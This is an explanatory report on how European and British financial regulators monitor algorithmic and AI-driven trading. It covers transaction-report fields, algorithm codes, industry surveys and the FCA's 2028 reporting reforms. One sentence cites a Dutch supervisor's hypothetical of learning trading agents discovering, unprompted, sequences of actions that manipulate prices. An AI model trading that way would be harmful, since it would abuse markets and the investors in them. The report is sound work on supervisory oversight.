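# How financial regulators monitor AI-driven trading and funds, and whether they could identify an AI as the decision-maker

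## What do financial regulators watch, and what does it mean for an AI to be the decision-maker?

Financial supervisors are the public authorities that oversee financial firms and markets. Britain has the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), and the United States has the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), among others. Each EU country has a national authority, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) works to keep their practices consistent. Much of what supervisors know about trading comes from the reports of completed trades, records of orders and fund filings that firms must hand over. Company registers add information about ownership, and supervisors can also inspect a firm or demand its documents.

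The European trading rules behind many of these records predate the widespread use of AI in trading, as the law firm CMS noted in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). AI systems can now choose investments as well as carry out orders, and at least one hedge fund says it has no human in the loop. Whether a supervisor could verify this claim from its own records depends first on who supplies them.

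### The path of an order

Suppose a saver puts money into a fund. The fund is a legal container for investors' pooled money and usually has no staff of its own. A fund manager, the firm legally responsible for the fund's investments, chooses what the fund holds. The manager decides to buy 50,000 shares in a listed company for the fund and sends an order to a broker. The broker splits the order and sends the parts to one or more trading venues, such as a stock exchange, which match them with other people's sell orders.

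The supervisor usually learns of a trade from the broker. Article 26 of the EU's Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation (MiFIR) requires an investment firm that executes a trade to report it by the close of the next working day. In EU and UK law, an investment firm is one with permission to deal, broker or manage client portfolios. If a member of a trading venue is not covered by MiFIR, the venue's operator reports the trade instead.

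Savers don't file these trade reports, and often fund managers don't either. Managers of UCITS (the EU's standard retail funds) and of alternative investment funds (a category that includes hedge funds) do not necessarily have to report, according to Deutsche Börse's *Transaction reporting*, a guide from the German exchange operator. Dechert's *MiFID II Transaction reporting*, a law firm's guide, likewise says the duty does not apply to an alternative fund manager that only runs its own funds. For such a fund, the trade report comes from the broker that received the order, and that broker may know nothing about how a person or an AI decided on it.

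How much this matters is disputed. The hedge fund trade body AIMA has argued that brokers' reports give the FCA what it needs to monitor markets and detect abuse, and that record-keeping rules let it obtain the details of a fund manager's trading separately. The FCA was not persuaded to exempt the portfolio managers that already report. According to Grant Thornton's *FCA consults on UK transaction reporting reforms*, only 44% of the reports that investing firms sent in 2024 duplicated a broker's report. Many of those firms trade for funds outside the UK, for which the FCA may have no broker's report. Exempting them would also leave the FCA unable to see 40–50% of corporate bond volumes in some sectors. It kept one exclusion, for firms that combine running funds with some other investment services. The FCA's own figures suggest that brokers' reports are a poor substitute for managers' reports,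 but it still relies on them for many funds.

Where it can, the FCA combines transaction reports with other filings, including those that alternative fund managers make about their funds. But the transaction report is the record closest to the individual trade, and in the example above the fund manager, who knows why the trade happened, did not write it.

### Owner, decider, executor

Press coverage of "AI-run" money often fails to distinguish between who owns the money, who or what makes the investment decision, and what executes it. In the example, savers own the money through the fund. The fund manager makes the investment decision, to buy this share and not another, through a person, a committee or a model. The broker and its software make most of the execution decisions, about how, where and when to buy.

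Knowing that a person owns an investment vehicle does not reveal who or what chooses its investments. A company with a single human owner could leave every investment decision to a language model, while a pension scheme with a million members might rely on one stock-picker who has never used one. Company registers of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company, record who owns it and at most part of how it is controlled.

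European law recognises the distinction. Article 26 requires a report to identify the parties on whose behalf the firm traded and, separately, the persons and computer algorithms responsible for the investment decision and for the execution. However, it refers to persons and algorithms "within the investment firm", which in the example means within the broker. The term "algorithms" also covers much more than AI.

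### Algorithmic trading is the wider category

Article 4(1)(39) of MiFID II, the EU directive that accompanies MiFIR, defines algorithmic trading as trading where "a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders" with limited or no human intervention (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2025). The parameters include whether to place the order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it afterwards. The definition excludes systems that only route orders to venues, confirm them, or process them without setting any parameter. The UK definition, in the FCA Handbook's *algorithmic trading* entry, is nearly the same.

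Algorithmic trading doesn't require a program that learns from data. A one-line rule that sells a share when its price drops below 90 qualifies, and so does a neural network trained on ten years of prices. Under ESMA's *Direct Electronic Access (DEA) and algorithmic trading* (2022), everyday execution software also qualifies if it splits a large order into small ones or automatically moves the unfilled part to another venue. A router that only picks a venue and leaves the order unchanged does not qualify. Under ESMA's *Algorithmic trading* (2016), neither does a firm that only passes a client's order to another firm that uses algorithms.

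A trade that a person approves can still count as involving "limited or no human intervention". A supplementary regulation, reproduced in its UK form in Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading*, treats the condition as met when an automated system makes decisions at any one of the stages of initiating, generating, routing or executing an order. Some firms might argue that they fall outside the definition if a trader must authorise orders before they are sent. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) says that this approval does not change the fact that an algorithm set the order's parameters.

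ESMA's *Algorithmic trading* (2017) also excludes from the definition an algorithm that only alerts a trader to an opportunity, provided that the execution is not algorithmic. The definition therefore covers a model that drafts an order for 2,000 shares at 41.20 and waits for a click. It does not cover the same model if it only sends a note that the share looks cheap and a person then works out the order and places it by hand, even though the model's influence on the investment could be identical.

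In its briefing, which does not bind firms or national authorities, ESMA says professional trading without computer algorithms is now an exception. CMS thinks this overlooks the many portfolio managers with no direct connection to a trading venue, and that criticism seems fair. Still, if most professional trading is algorithmic, calling it "algorithmic" does little to single out trading that uses AI. ESMA also acknowledges that neither MiFID II nor its detailed technical standard for algorithmic trading specifically addresses AI.

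### Four degrees of AI involvement

"The AI makes the decisions" can describe quite different arrangements, and it helps to fix four of them.

1. AI advises a human. The system researches, ranks or warns, and a person chooses. Bracket22, the subject of the Chinese-language article Wallstreetcn's *关掉“古法研究型”后，他用AI Agent做了一家“AI时代对冲基金”*, consists of its founder, Brian Kelly, and four AI agents, meaning AI systems that plan and take a series of actions with little human input. One agent develops quantitative strategies, another does technical analysis, a third tries to demolish the investment case, and a fourth coordinates the rest and brings Kelly the results. Kelly trades only personal money and makes the final decision.

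2. AI executes a human's decision. A portfolio manager settles on 50,000 shares, and a model that has learned from past trading picks the size and moment of each purchase. The Dutch supervisor, in AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), includes improving execution among the uses firms may make of self-learning algorithms.

3. AI decides within a mandate that a human supervises. A person sets the limits (which instruments, how much risk, what size of loss stops everything), watches the results and steps in when something looks wrong. Inside the limits the system picks the trades. Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* (2026) describes Americans handing their stock portfolios to AI agents, which is roughly this arrangement on a household scale, assuming that the owners keep watching.

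4. AI decides and the responsible human only signs. Someone holds formal authority over the portfolio and approves whatever the system proposes, or approved a very broad mandate once and has not looked since.

*No human in the loop* (Knab, 2026) reports that AI handles every trade at Standard Signal, a New York hedge fund. If so, no person picks the individual trades, which rules out the first two arrangements. But this public description doesn't show whether anyone at the fund reviews the portfolio each evening, tightens limits after a bad week, or would overrule the system if it proposed something strange.

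It is generally hard to tell whether a person supervises an AI's trades or only signs off on them, because both arrangements can put the same firm's name on the same order through the same broker, with the same approval on file. They differ in what the person would do if they disagreed with the AI, and such disagreements may be rare. A manager who reads every proposal and rejects one in two hundred will produce almost the same trades as one who reads none. Better evidence exists inside the firm, including rejected proposals, changes to limits, and the time between a proposal and its approval. This evidence is still ambiguous, because a manager who never objects might simply have a good model. Supervision can also lapse without any change to the firm's documents, since someone who checked every trade in January may have stopped by June.

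AFM warns that control could in future become hard to locate where several parties share it, or where agents create further agents. As of April 2026, it said, fully autonomous trading by AI agents was not widespread and typically remained subject to approvals and governance that humans had designed.

### Why supervisors want to know, and who answers for the trade

Market surveillance serves purposes that long predate AI. According to the FCA's *Improving the UK transaction reporting regime* (2025), the regulator uses transaction reports to detect and investigate market abuse, prevent financial crime, monitor how markets function, supervise firms, shape policy and respond to crises. It shares the reports with the Bank of England, which uses them to monitor liquidity, the ease of buying and selling, in core markets. The FCA estimates that firms spend £493 million a year meeting the reporting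 requirements, and its *PS26/15* (2026) contains final rules for a slimmer regime from 3 April 2028. Regulators would have to weigh any proposal to record more about AI against this pressure to collect less.

Market abuse means insider dealing and market manipulation. One worry is that systems that learn could manipulate markets without anyone instructing them to. In a deliberately pessimistic thought experiment, AFM imagines agents discovering that certain sequences of actions move prices profitably. According to ESMA's briefing, supervisors must also be able to trace abusive or disorderly trading to a particular strategy, which is difficult when a firm runs many algorithms at once.

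AI trading could threaten financial stability if similar models using similar data all sell at once. AFM cites an example from April 2025, when a false post on X about a pause in US tariffs preceded a swing in the S&P 500 share index from −4.7% to +3.4% within minutes. People can trade on rumours too, so the episode is better evidence of how quickly markets react than of any effect specific to AI. But it shows why a supervisor might care what is making decisions across many firms, even when each firm is acting lawfully.

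The remaining reason is accountability, which the law assigns without settling whether the AI is the decision-maker. An investment firm that trades with an algorithm from an outside supplier remains, in ESMA's words, "fully and solely responsible" for complying with the algorithmic trading rules, even if the supplier is outside the EU and has no authorisation there. Where one firm's algorithm generates an order and another firm executes it, ESMA holds the executing firm responsible, or both firms if both are investment firms trading algorithmically. CMS finds it unclear how this would work in practice. Read literally, ESMA's position could make a broker responsible for an algorithm it has never seen.

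These duties apply under all four arrangements. A fund manager remains responsible for a trade even if the model chose it, and a supervisor does not have to prove that the model chose it before holding the firm to account. The AFM says that agents cannot currently enter capital markets directly, because access runs through brokers and the venues' own controls. If agents begin trading directly with one another, the AFM wants to preserve this accountability. It proposes that every agent able to submit, change or cancel an order should have a "sponsor-of-record", a person or legal entity, and that any agent created by another agent should inherit its creator's regulatory status.

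## How much trading and fund management is done by AI, and how do regulators know?

There is no reliable figure for how much trading or fund management AI does. Supervisors have questioned samples of firms and searched fund documents for mentions of AI. Their results range from at least 80% of certain trading algorithms at four Dutch firms to about 0.3% of EU funds. Much of that gap comes from differences in what they counted.

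### Dutch trading algorithms

The high figure comes from *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, published in 2023 by the AFM, the Dutch supervisor. In 2022 the AFM sent a questionnaire to firms that trade at high frequency with their own money, then interviewed their specialists. The sample was four major firms, according to the AFM's *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms*. Between 80% and 100% of their algorithms for trading shares and futures had a machine learning component, a part that learns from data. In options, the firms used machine learning more to estimate inputs such as volatility.

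This doesn't mean that a learning system ran 80% of the trading. Suppose an algorithm buys a share if it forecasts that the price will be higher one second from now. Experienced traders could write the forecasting rule, for example by assuming that a share that has risen more than 1% in ten seconds will keep rising. Or a statistical model could learn to make the forecast from past data, using a thousand inputs. The AFM counts the version with the statistical model as machine learning and the version with the traders' rule as ordinary programming, although both use the forecast in the same way to decide whether to buy.

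Most of the algorithms it found were of this kind. Their models predicted prices over very short periods, mainly from the order book (the list of outstanding buy and sell orders), and the software then sent, changed or cancelled orders according to fixed rules. None of the firms used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions to take by trial and error, though most thought it might become promising. The software therefore chose individual trades by applying rules that people had written for turning forecasts into orders.

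The AFM also found that firms' answers depended on the wording of the question. A firm might say no when asked whether it uses machine learning in its trading, but yes when asked whether its algorithms use the output of any machine learning technique to set a price or a volatility estimate. Every survey discussed below has this problem, and most of them ask about "AI", an even vaguer term.

The AFM cautioned that its findings were not representative even of high-frequency trading. They also give a share of algorithms, which could be very different from the share of trades or of money. Yet when the AFM published an exploratory study of AI's risks in April 2026, it cited its 2023 work as evidence that machine learning was widespread in algorithmic trading. Its more recent judgement that fully autonomous trading by AI agents is not widespread may well be right, but the AFM did not give a number.

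### The view from trading desks

Practitioners describe something similar in *AI in Trading* (February 2026), from the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a private body that writes standards for wholesale markets. The paper draws on discussions with FMSB members, not a count of AI use. Members most often use AI in small modules within larger trading systems, to forecast prices, estimate how easily something will trade or recommend a venue. For example, an algorithm might split up a large order by conventional rules and use AI only to predict the prices and volumes it will encounter. Limits on price and order size are separate from the AI, and human traders can intervene.

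FMSB and the AFM define AI differently, so the same price forecast could count as machine learning for the AFM but fall outside FMSB's review. FMSB treats simple regressions as traditional methods and excludes them, while the AFM includes linear regression among its examples of machine learning.

FMSB also reports that no market-facing AI in wholesale markets operates with full autonomy, and that generative AI is not known to be used directly for trading. It says investment strategies that give AI broad discretion to invest, trade and monitor its own performance are a longer-term prospect. This seems to conflict with reports that AI handles every trade at Standard Signal, the New York hedge fund.

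Both accounts could be accurate. A young hedge fund might not be among the firms that FMSB consulted, and FMSB is mostly concerned with pricing and execution, not with which shares a fund should own. A fund could also leave every investment decision to a model while its broker's conventional controls check each order before it reaches the market. FMSB would probably not call this arrangement fully autonomous, but the AI would still be choosing the investments. FMSB is also an industry body, and it sees no clear need for separate AI rules.

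### Asking firms directly

In the broadest European survey, ESMA and some national authorities asked firms in the third quarter of 2025 about their use of AI. They received 728 responses, mostly from investment managers, investment firms and banks. According to ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), 45% of respondents had no AI in use or in development. The others reported 836 uses, mainly drafting and summarising text, processing data, writing code and helping staff. Only 10 of these were in algorithmic trading, 3 in high-frequency trading and 19 in portfolio optimisation. Firms described 5% of all uses as highly autonomous, with the "human out of the loop".

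Thirteen trading uses across the EU is surprisingly few given the AFM's findings, and I doubt the figure reflects how much AI is used in trading.

Finance Magnates' *Finance Firms Keep 87% of AI Use Cases Internal* notes that ESMA asked each firm for no more than three principal uses. A bank with dozens of AI tools could therefore easily leave out its trading models. The sample also leans heavily towards Portugal (184 firms) and Malta (135), with only 10 responses from Germany and 8 from the Netherlands, where the AFM had found machine learning in most of the algorithms it examined.

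In the same month as the survey results, ESMA (2026) announced its briefing on algorithmic trading and referred to the "extended use of artificial intelligence in algorithmic trading", which suggests wider use than the survey results do.

National results can differ greatly from the EU total. The French markets authority's study, conducted with ESMA, drew 100 responses (AMF, 2026). Among respondents providing financial services, 90% used AI or planned to do so soon. Counting plans raises the figure, as does including more large firms in the sample. In ESMA's survey, 96% of large firms used AI or planned to, while 65% of firms with ten or fewer staff reported no uses.

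Britain's latest figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), its fourth survey with the FCA. Participation was voluntary, though Berchem (2026), in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, encouraged all firms to respond. The results, published on 26 October, put adoption at 86%, with little use of AI for autonomous trading and execution, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*. In 2024, adoption was 75% among 118 firms, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. Adoption has very likely risen since then, but because the samples are small and participation is voluntary, some of the increase could come from a change in which firms answered.

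Some 80% of the survey's respondents had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades within the next year. These figures come from 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of Financial Times reporting. About 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, so 2% is only a few firms. The survey covers the whole financial sector, so an agent that answers customers' emails presumably counts the same as one that researches shares.

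According to the same article, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater are among the institutions that do not let AI decide trades by itself. Yet Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that Bridgewater had started a fund of nearly $2 billion that bases its decisions mainly on machine learning. Both reports can be true if people at Bridgewater supervise the model and can overrule it, but such a fund could answer either yes or no to a survey that asked only whether AI "decides".

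Firms may also know less about their own AI than they need to answer the surveys accurately. In the British survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, and only 24% of firms said they understood these third-party systems in depth.

### Searching fund documents

ESMA has also searched fund documents for mentions of AI, a method that does not depend on firms answering questions. For *Artificial intelligence in EU investment funds* (2025), it looked for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" in 22 languages across 825,000 documents from 44,000 funds, including prospectuses, the short information sheets that retail investors receive, and marketing material. Its researchers then read the passages to separate funds that use AI to invest from funds that merely invest in AI companies.

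About 0.3% of the funds examined, or 145, said they used AI or machine learning in their investment process. The number on the market at any one time doubled from 57 in early 2020 to 115 in mid-2023, then slipped to 106 in the first quarter of 2024. Together those funds held just over €13 billion.

AI appeared to be the main driver of investment decisions in only about 30% of the 145 funds. ESMA put a fund in this group if, for example, its prospectus described investing primarily through a stock-scoring model that uses AI. It left out a fund whose manager used machine learning to help identify promising shares. The AI-driven funds were small and held 5% of the assets, which works out at roughly €650 million. ESMA acknowledges that the classification was partly subjective, since it is not always clear from the documents how much human judgement remains.

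This is the closest thing to an official count of funds that publicly say an AI chooses their investments. But the documents came mostly from UCITS, with little coverage of alternative funds, so the search would tend to miss a hedge fund like Standard Signal. The data also stop in early 2024, before most of the recent progress in AI agents.

Searches like this depend heavily on reading the hits afterwards. Wong (2025) screened the prospectuses of 87,090 equity funds worldwide for a longer list of AI-related terms and got 16,529 hits, or 19%. These hits still needed further analysis to establish which funds actually used AI. Quoted alone, the 19% figure would suggest that AI was about sixty times as common in funds as ESMA found.

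### Exaggeration and silence

Documents and surveys both rely on firms to describe themselves, and some firms exaggerate. In March 2024 the SEC settled its first cases over "AI-washing", or false claims about the use of AI, with two investment advisers. Delphia had claimed that its AI used clients' data to help choose investments, but the SEC found that it lacked this capability. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. Together they paid $400,000 in penalties. Later that year the SEC settled with Rimar Capital over claims that it used AI to trade automatically for clients.

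The claims in these cases were public, but showing them to be false required evidence of what the firms had built. A text search like ESMA's would have counted Delphia as an AI user. In Europe, the AFM warned in 2026 that listed companies making false claims about AI could breach the ban on market manipulation, and said companies should be able to substantiate their claims.

Other firms use AI without declaring it. ESMA cites a 2024 survey by the consultancy Mercer in which 54% of asset managers worldwide said they used AI in their investment strategies or research, although only 14% considered it a key part of the process. Only 0.3% of EU funds declare using AI, which suggests a lot of undeclared use, even though the survey counted managers rather than funds. ESMA thinks managers largely leave out AI tools that support intermediate steps, because disclosure documents usually focus on a fund's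 strategy.

Bagattini (2024), an ESMA economist, suggested in conference slides that clients' distrust of "black box" investing could also limit what funds say about AI, and that funds had little incentive to exaggerate their use of it. The American cases show that at least some advisers saw an incentive to exaggerate. The incentive probably depends on the customer. An app selling to retail investors might gain from sounding futuristic, while a manager seeking pension fund clients might prefer to emphasize its experienced staff.

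These errors are hard to correct for because they run in opposite directions and nobody has measured either. The number of funds publicly claimed to be run by AI could therefore be higher or lower than the real number.

### From a percentage to a particular fund

These counts give a supervisor reason to expect machine learning inside fast trading algorithms and, at least for now, to treat a firm that gives its AI agents real autonomy as unusual. None of the counts measures trades, so a supervisor can't use them to work out what share of yesterday's trades an AI chose.

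The surveys also wouldn't help much in finding a particular AI-run fund. Participation is often voluntary, so a fund that prefers not to discuss its methods can decline to answer. Firms that do respond largely can't be identified from the published results. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), for example, presents responses in anonymised and aggregated form.

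In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial authorities in major economies, reported that most authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring AI adoption and lacked common definitions and comparable data. In April 2026 the Bank of England and its banking supervision arm told the government that they would keep talking to industry through an AI Consortium and roundtables, according to RegAlert (2026).

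The figures that supervisors have published on AI adoption come from questionnaires, interviews and fund documents, not from the trade reports that firms file every day. Supervisors also have other sources, including trading data and the disclosures that some firms must make about their algorithms.

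## What do European and British trade reports say about who or what decided?

In the EU and the UK, a transaction report has two fields for the person or algorithm responsible for a trade. These fields are the closest thing in current European law to a record that a machine made a particular investment decision.

The technical standard RTS 22 lists what a transaction report under MiFIR must contain. It took effect in 2018, and Britain kept its own copy after leaving the EU. Field 57, "investment decision within firm", holds a code for the person or algorithm that chose to buy or sell. Field 59, "execution within firm", holds a code for the person or algorithm responsible for carrying out that choice. A supervisor can therefore see whether the firm attributes the decision to a person or an algorithm. It is much harder to tell whether the algorithm uses AI, and the firm that files the report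 is often not the one that made the decision.

### Codes for people and codes for algorithms

Depending on nationality, a human decision-maker's code is a national identity number, a passport number, or a string built from the person's name and date of birth. Marie Roy, an imaginary French portfolio manager born on 14 March 1985, would appear as FR19850314MARIEROY##, with hash signs filling the space left by her short surname. Her code would stay the same if she moved to another firm.

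Algorithms have no official identity, so the firm makes up a code of up to 50 characters, called a designation. Article 8 of RTS 22, whose British version is in the FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, requires the designation to be unique for each set of code or trading strategy, whichever instruments or markets the algorithm trades. The firm must use it consistently for that algorithm or version of the algorithm. The designation must also be unique over time, so the firm cannot give a retired algorithm's designation to its successor.

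If a program trades London shares in the morning and share futures in the afternoon, both sets of reports should carry the same designation. A supervisor can then collect every trade that the firm attributed to the program, see when it started, and look for patterns that would not show up in the firm's trading as a whole. This helps supervisors trace suspicious trades to one strategy among dozens.

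Suppose Roy works for an investment firm that manages a client's portfolio, and the firm buys 2,000 shares for the client using an execution program. Its report might contain any of these entries, in which the algorithm codes are invented:

| What happened | Field 57: investment decision | Field 59: execution |
|---|---|---|
| Roy chose the share after reading an AI system's research | FR19850314MARIEROY## | EXEC0021 |
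| A fixed rule chose the share | EQ0417 | EXEC0021 |
| A language model chose the share, within limits that Roy monitors | EQ0533 | EXEC0021 |
| The language model chose the share, and Roy approved it unread | EQ0533 or Roy's code, depending on the firm's criteria | EXEC0021 |
| The client chose the share and told the firm to buy it | blank | EXEC0021 |

These entries don't show that EQ0417 is a rule, perhaps only a few lines long, and that EQ0533 is a language model. The firm could have picked a more descriptive code, such as LLMEQUITY01, but it doesn't have to. It could also call the rule AISELECT01, and that code would pass all three tests. To find out what EQ0533 is, a supervisor has to ask the firm or check whatever information the firm has separately provided about its algorithms.

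In November 2025 the FCA consulted on a redesign of British transaction reports, but none of its 72 questions was about the kind of algorithm behind a trade. The FCA did consider collecting more information about the people identified as investment or execution decision-makers, of whom there were 35,316 in 2024 reports. It looked at requiring their full names and dates of birth as well as their codes, but dropped the idea after most respondents objected, citing the cost and the risk of cyber-attacks on data about wealthy people.

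The tests for a designation are also hard to apply to systems that learn. Suppose a firm retrains its stock-picking model every night on the latest prices. The surrounding software and the strategy as the firm would describe it stay the same, but the model may now prefer quite different shares. Article 8 refers to a "version of the algorithm" without defining it, so a firm might reasonably treat the retrained model as the same algorithm or as a new one each morning. Keeping the same code could hide a large change in behaviour, while assigning a new one each trading day would produce about 250 codes a year and make the model's history hard to follow.

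Designations are also meaningful only within the firm that assigned them. If twenty firms picked shares with the same commercial language model, their reports would contain twenty unrelated codes. A supervisor worried about firms with similar models selling at the same moment could see the sales, but could not tell from these fields that the firms shared a model.

### When a person and a program decide together

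Much of the AI use that firms describe in surveys involves people and software working together, so it matters how firms report joint decisions. When several people make an investment decision, Article 8 requires the firm to identify the person with primary responsibility, using criteria set in advance. The article does not mention investment decisions shared between a person and an algorithm, though the corresponding rule on execution does cover shared decisions of that kind.

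The FCA has tried to fill this gap with new rules, *Markets in Financial Instruments (Record Keeping, Transaction Reporting and Reference Data)* (2026), which will replace Britain's copy of RTS 22 in April 2028. The rule for transaction reports applies where "more than one person or algorithm" takes the investment decision, but it requires the firm to determine "the person" with primary responsibility. A matching rule for order records refers to the person or algorithm primarily responsible, which is probably what the FCA intends in both places. Read literally, though, the rule for transaction reports would require a firm to name the analyst whenever an analyst and a model chose a share together.

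On either reading, the firm writes its own criteria. The FCA adds guidance that anyone named as primarily responsible should have "a level of practical involvement" in the decisions, and that senior managers who have little to do with individual transactions may not be appropriate to name. If Roy approves every proposal unread, naming the model seems to fit this guidance better, because clicking a button gives her little practical involvement in choosing shares. Her firm might reply that she can refuse any trade, but the supervisor couldn't tell from the report whether she has ever refused one.

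The two fields may also treat human approval differently. For the execution field, the 2028 rules define an algorithm as any system that "automatically executes transactions without human intervention". The investment decision field has no such definition. If a model drafts an order and waits for a trader's click, ESMA counts that as algorithmic trading. But the click is arguably a human intervention, so the firm might put the trader's code in the execution field. The firm could then be subject to the algorithmic trading rules while its reports attributed the execution of every trade to a person.

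### Orders that never become trades

Transaction reports cover only completed trades, but some kinds of manipulation depend on orders that the trader intends to cancel. For these, supervisors use order records. A companion standard, RTS 24, requires trading venues to record every order, including those the sender later changes or cancels and those the venue rejects.

Fields 4 and 5 of the order record correspond to fields 57 and 59 of the transaction report and use the same kinds of codes. Other fields identify the firm that submitted the order and its client, and show whether the client used direct electronic access, which lets a client send orders to the venue under a member's trading code. The venue must also keep details that link each order to any resulting trade. A supervisor could therefore find that program EQ0533 placed 400 orders in an hour and cancelled 390 of them, and check what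 it bought or sold with the other ten. That would be good evidence of how the program trades, but not of what kind of program it is.

Unlike transaction reports, order records stay with the venue until a supervisor asks for them. British rules require venues to keep them for at least five years and hand them over promptly on written request. The FCA uses order data every day to look for suspicious activity. It banned three people after finding that they had manipulated the market through their orders in Italian government bond futures, and a tribunal upheld the ban in July 2025.

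### When another firm made the decision

The biggest limitation is that the fields cover only decisions made "within firm", the phrase used in their names. Under Article 8, a firm fills in the investment decision field only if it invests its own money or manages a client's portfolio under a discretionary mandate, meaning the client has authorised it to choose investments. A broker that carries out someone else's order leaves the field blank.

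As a result, the same model can appear in trade reports in one case but not in another. Suppose first that Roy's firm uses its language model to manage a pension scheme's portfolio. The rules count choosing an investment under a mandate as "executing" a transaction, even if a broker does the buying. Roy's firm must therefore report the trade, normally in its own report, and enter EQ0533 in field 57.

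Now suppose an identical model picks shares for a hedge fund whose manager runs only its own funds. The manager has no duty to report, so its broker reports the trade and names its client as the buyer. If the client is the fund and the manager acts under a power of representation (a legal authority to decide for the fund), the broker identifies the manager in the "buyer decision maker" field. The broker leaves the investment decision field blank. In the execution field, it identifies its own trader or algorithm, or enters the code NORE ("no one responsible within the firm") if the client decided how to execute the order.

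The buyer decision maker field cannot record an AI or any other algorithm, because it accepts only a legal entity identifier (LEI) for an organisation or a personal identifier for a human being. The FCA also specifies that where an investment firm made the decision, the broker must enter the firm's identity and not that of the individual inside it. The supervisor would therefore learn that the hedge fund's manager decided to buy, but not how the manager decided.

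The regulator would learn even less when the broker's client is the fund manager, because the broker then reports the manager as the buyer. The FCA does not expect a reporting firm to identify the ultimate client behind its direct client.

Fund managers that trade directly on a venue without a broker are an exception. The venue must report the trade for them, and its report must include the designation of any algorithm within the manager that made the investment decision. So a manager's model could appear in the data if the manager is a member of an exchange, and disappear from it if the manager starts using a broker.

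When one firm uses another's algorithm, each firm reports only its own person or algorithm, according to ESMA's published answers to firms' questions. Suppose Roy chooses a share and a colleague sends the order to a bank, which executes it with its own program. Roy's firm would report the colleague as responsible for execution, because the rules treat choosing which firm to send an order to as an execution decision. The program would appear only in the bank's report. A supervisor could combine the two reports, but the one from Roy's firm alone would show only human decisions.

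There is a dispute over whether reports from "buy-side" firms, which invest for themselves or for clients, merely duplicate their brokers' reports. The FCA noted that the two do not overlap on the client's details or on the investment and execution decision-makers. The decision-maker details, which brokers cannot duplicate, are the ones needed to find out whether a person or an algorithm chose a trade.

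The FCA's examples of how it uses buy-side reports mostly concern which firms traded. It has used the reports to study how hedge funds traded government bonds after the US tariff announcements of April 2025, and how UK firms dealt in instruments linked to Russia in early 2022. LEIs are well suited to this work. A study of how models behave would also need the algorithm designations and a way to find out what each one stands for.

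### Britain's rules from April 2028

The FCA made its new rules on 30 July 2026 and published them on 3 August. They cut transaction reports from 65 fields to 52. The investment decision and execution fields keep their basic design and become fields 51 and 52. The FCA expects the whole package to save firms more than £100 million a year. Therese Chambers, one of its two heads of enforcement and market oversight, called the reports "the backbone" of its market oversight, according to International Adviser's *FCA reporting overhaul to save financial firms £100m a year*.

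The FCA will mostly receive less information about who or what decided. In several places it acknowledged that the information was useful but judged it too expensive to collect.

#### Fund managers stay outside

The FCA had asked whether the duty to report should depend on what a firm does rather than on its licence. This change could have ended the exclusion for fund managers that also provide some investment services. Some respondents thought it would improve market monitoring. Others replied that these managers already report under the rules for funds, and that the change would be expensive for little data and would put Britain at a disadvantage internationally. The FCA agreed that the benefit would not justify the cost.

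The decision is understandable if the purpose is to catch insider dealing, because a broker's report identifies the firm behind the trade. But it means a fund manager's stock-picking model will generally still not appear in British trade reports unless the manager trades directly on a venue.

#### Sending firms no longer pass on the algorithm

The rules will also change for investment firms that do have to report. Currently, a firm that sends an order to another firm can avoid filing its own report if it passes on ten pieces of information for the other firm to include, among them the designation of the person or algorithm that made the investment decision. From 2028 that designation will be dropped, and the firm will pass on only four pieces of information: the client, anyone who made the decision for the client under a power of representation, the capacity in which the sending firm traded,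 and the sending firm's LEI.

Suppose Roy's firm signs such an agreement with its broker. In its report on the pension scheme's trade, the broker will name the scheme as buyer and Roy's firm as the decision-maker. It will leave the investment decision field blank because nobody at the broker made the decision. EQ0533 will not appear in the report, so a trade that carries an algorithm designation today could look much like a hedge fund's trade when it reaches the FCA in 2028.

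The FCA explained that the arrangement was hard to use because firms often regard information about their traders and algorithms as highly sensitive and do not want to give it to a broker. It called the information valuable and said it would request it from the sending firm when needed. Firms also find clients' identities awkward to pass on, but the FCA insisted on keeping those so that it can see who is taking part in transactions.

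For now, few trades go through this arrangement. 164 firms reported on behalf of a sending firm in 2024, and 0.38% of reports named one. But the FCA wants more firms to use it and has opened it to firms trading with their own money, as well as those that pass on clients' orders. If more firms do, fewer reports will show whether a person or an algorithm made the investment decision.

The strongest opposition came from UK Finance (2026), which represents banks and other financial firms. It welcomed the reforms in general but "strongly" opposed this part, which it feared could dilute the rest. Firms had earlier told the FCA that they were reluctant to take responsibility for the accuracy of another firm's data. The final rules place that responsibility on the sending firm. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes policy statement in relation to transaction reporting* (2026) explains that the FCA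 went ahead despite the industry's concerns, and that the arrangement remains optional.

#### A code for unnamed humans

Trading venues report on behalf of members that have no reporting duty of their own, many of them foreign. These reports made up 6% of the total in 2024 and covered firms from 85 countries. They identified 10,663 individual decision-makers at 1,710 firms. The venues complained that members were sometimes unwilling to hand over their traders' personal details. The FCA accepted that having to do so might be discouraging firms from trading in Britain. It also accepted that the data contained frequent errors because venues couldn't check it.

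It first proposed that venues leave the fields blank when a human made the decision. The final rules instead introduce the code NPEX, which shows that a natural person made the decision but does not identify them. If an algorithm made the decision, the venue must still give the algorithm's designation.

NPEX is more useful than a blank field for telling human decisions from machine ones. A blank field might mean that a person decided, that another firm made the decision, or that someone forgot to fill it in. By entering NPEX, a firm states that a person was responsible. It can easily make that claim because it doesn't have to supply a name that a supervisor could check. The trading venue can only repeat what its member tells it, and a firm might consider NPEX correct even if its trader approves a model's proposals without reading them.

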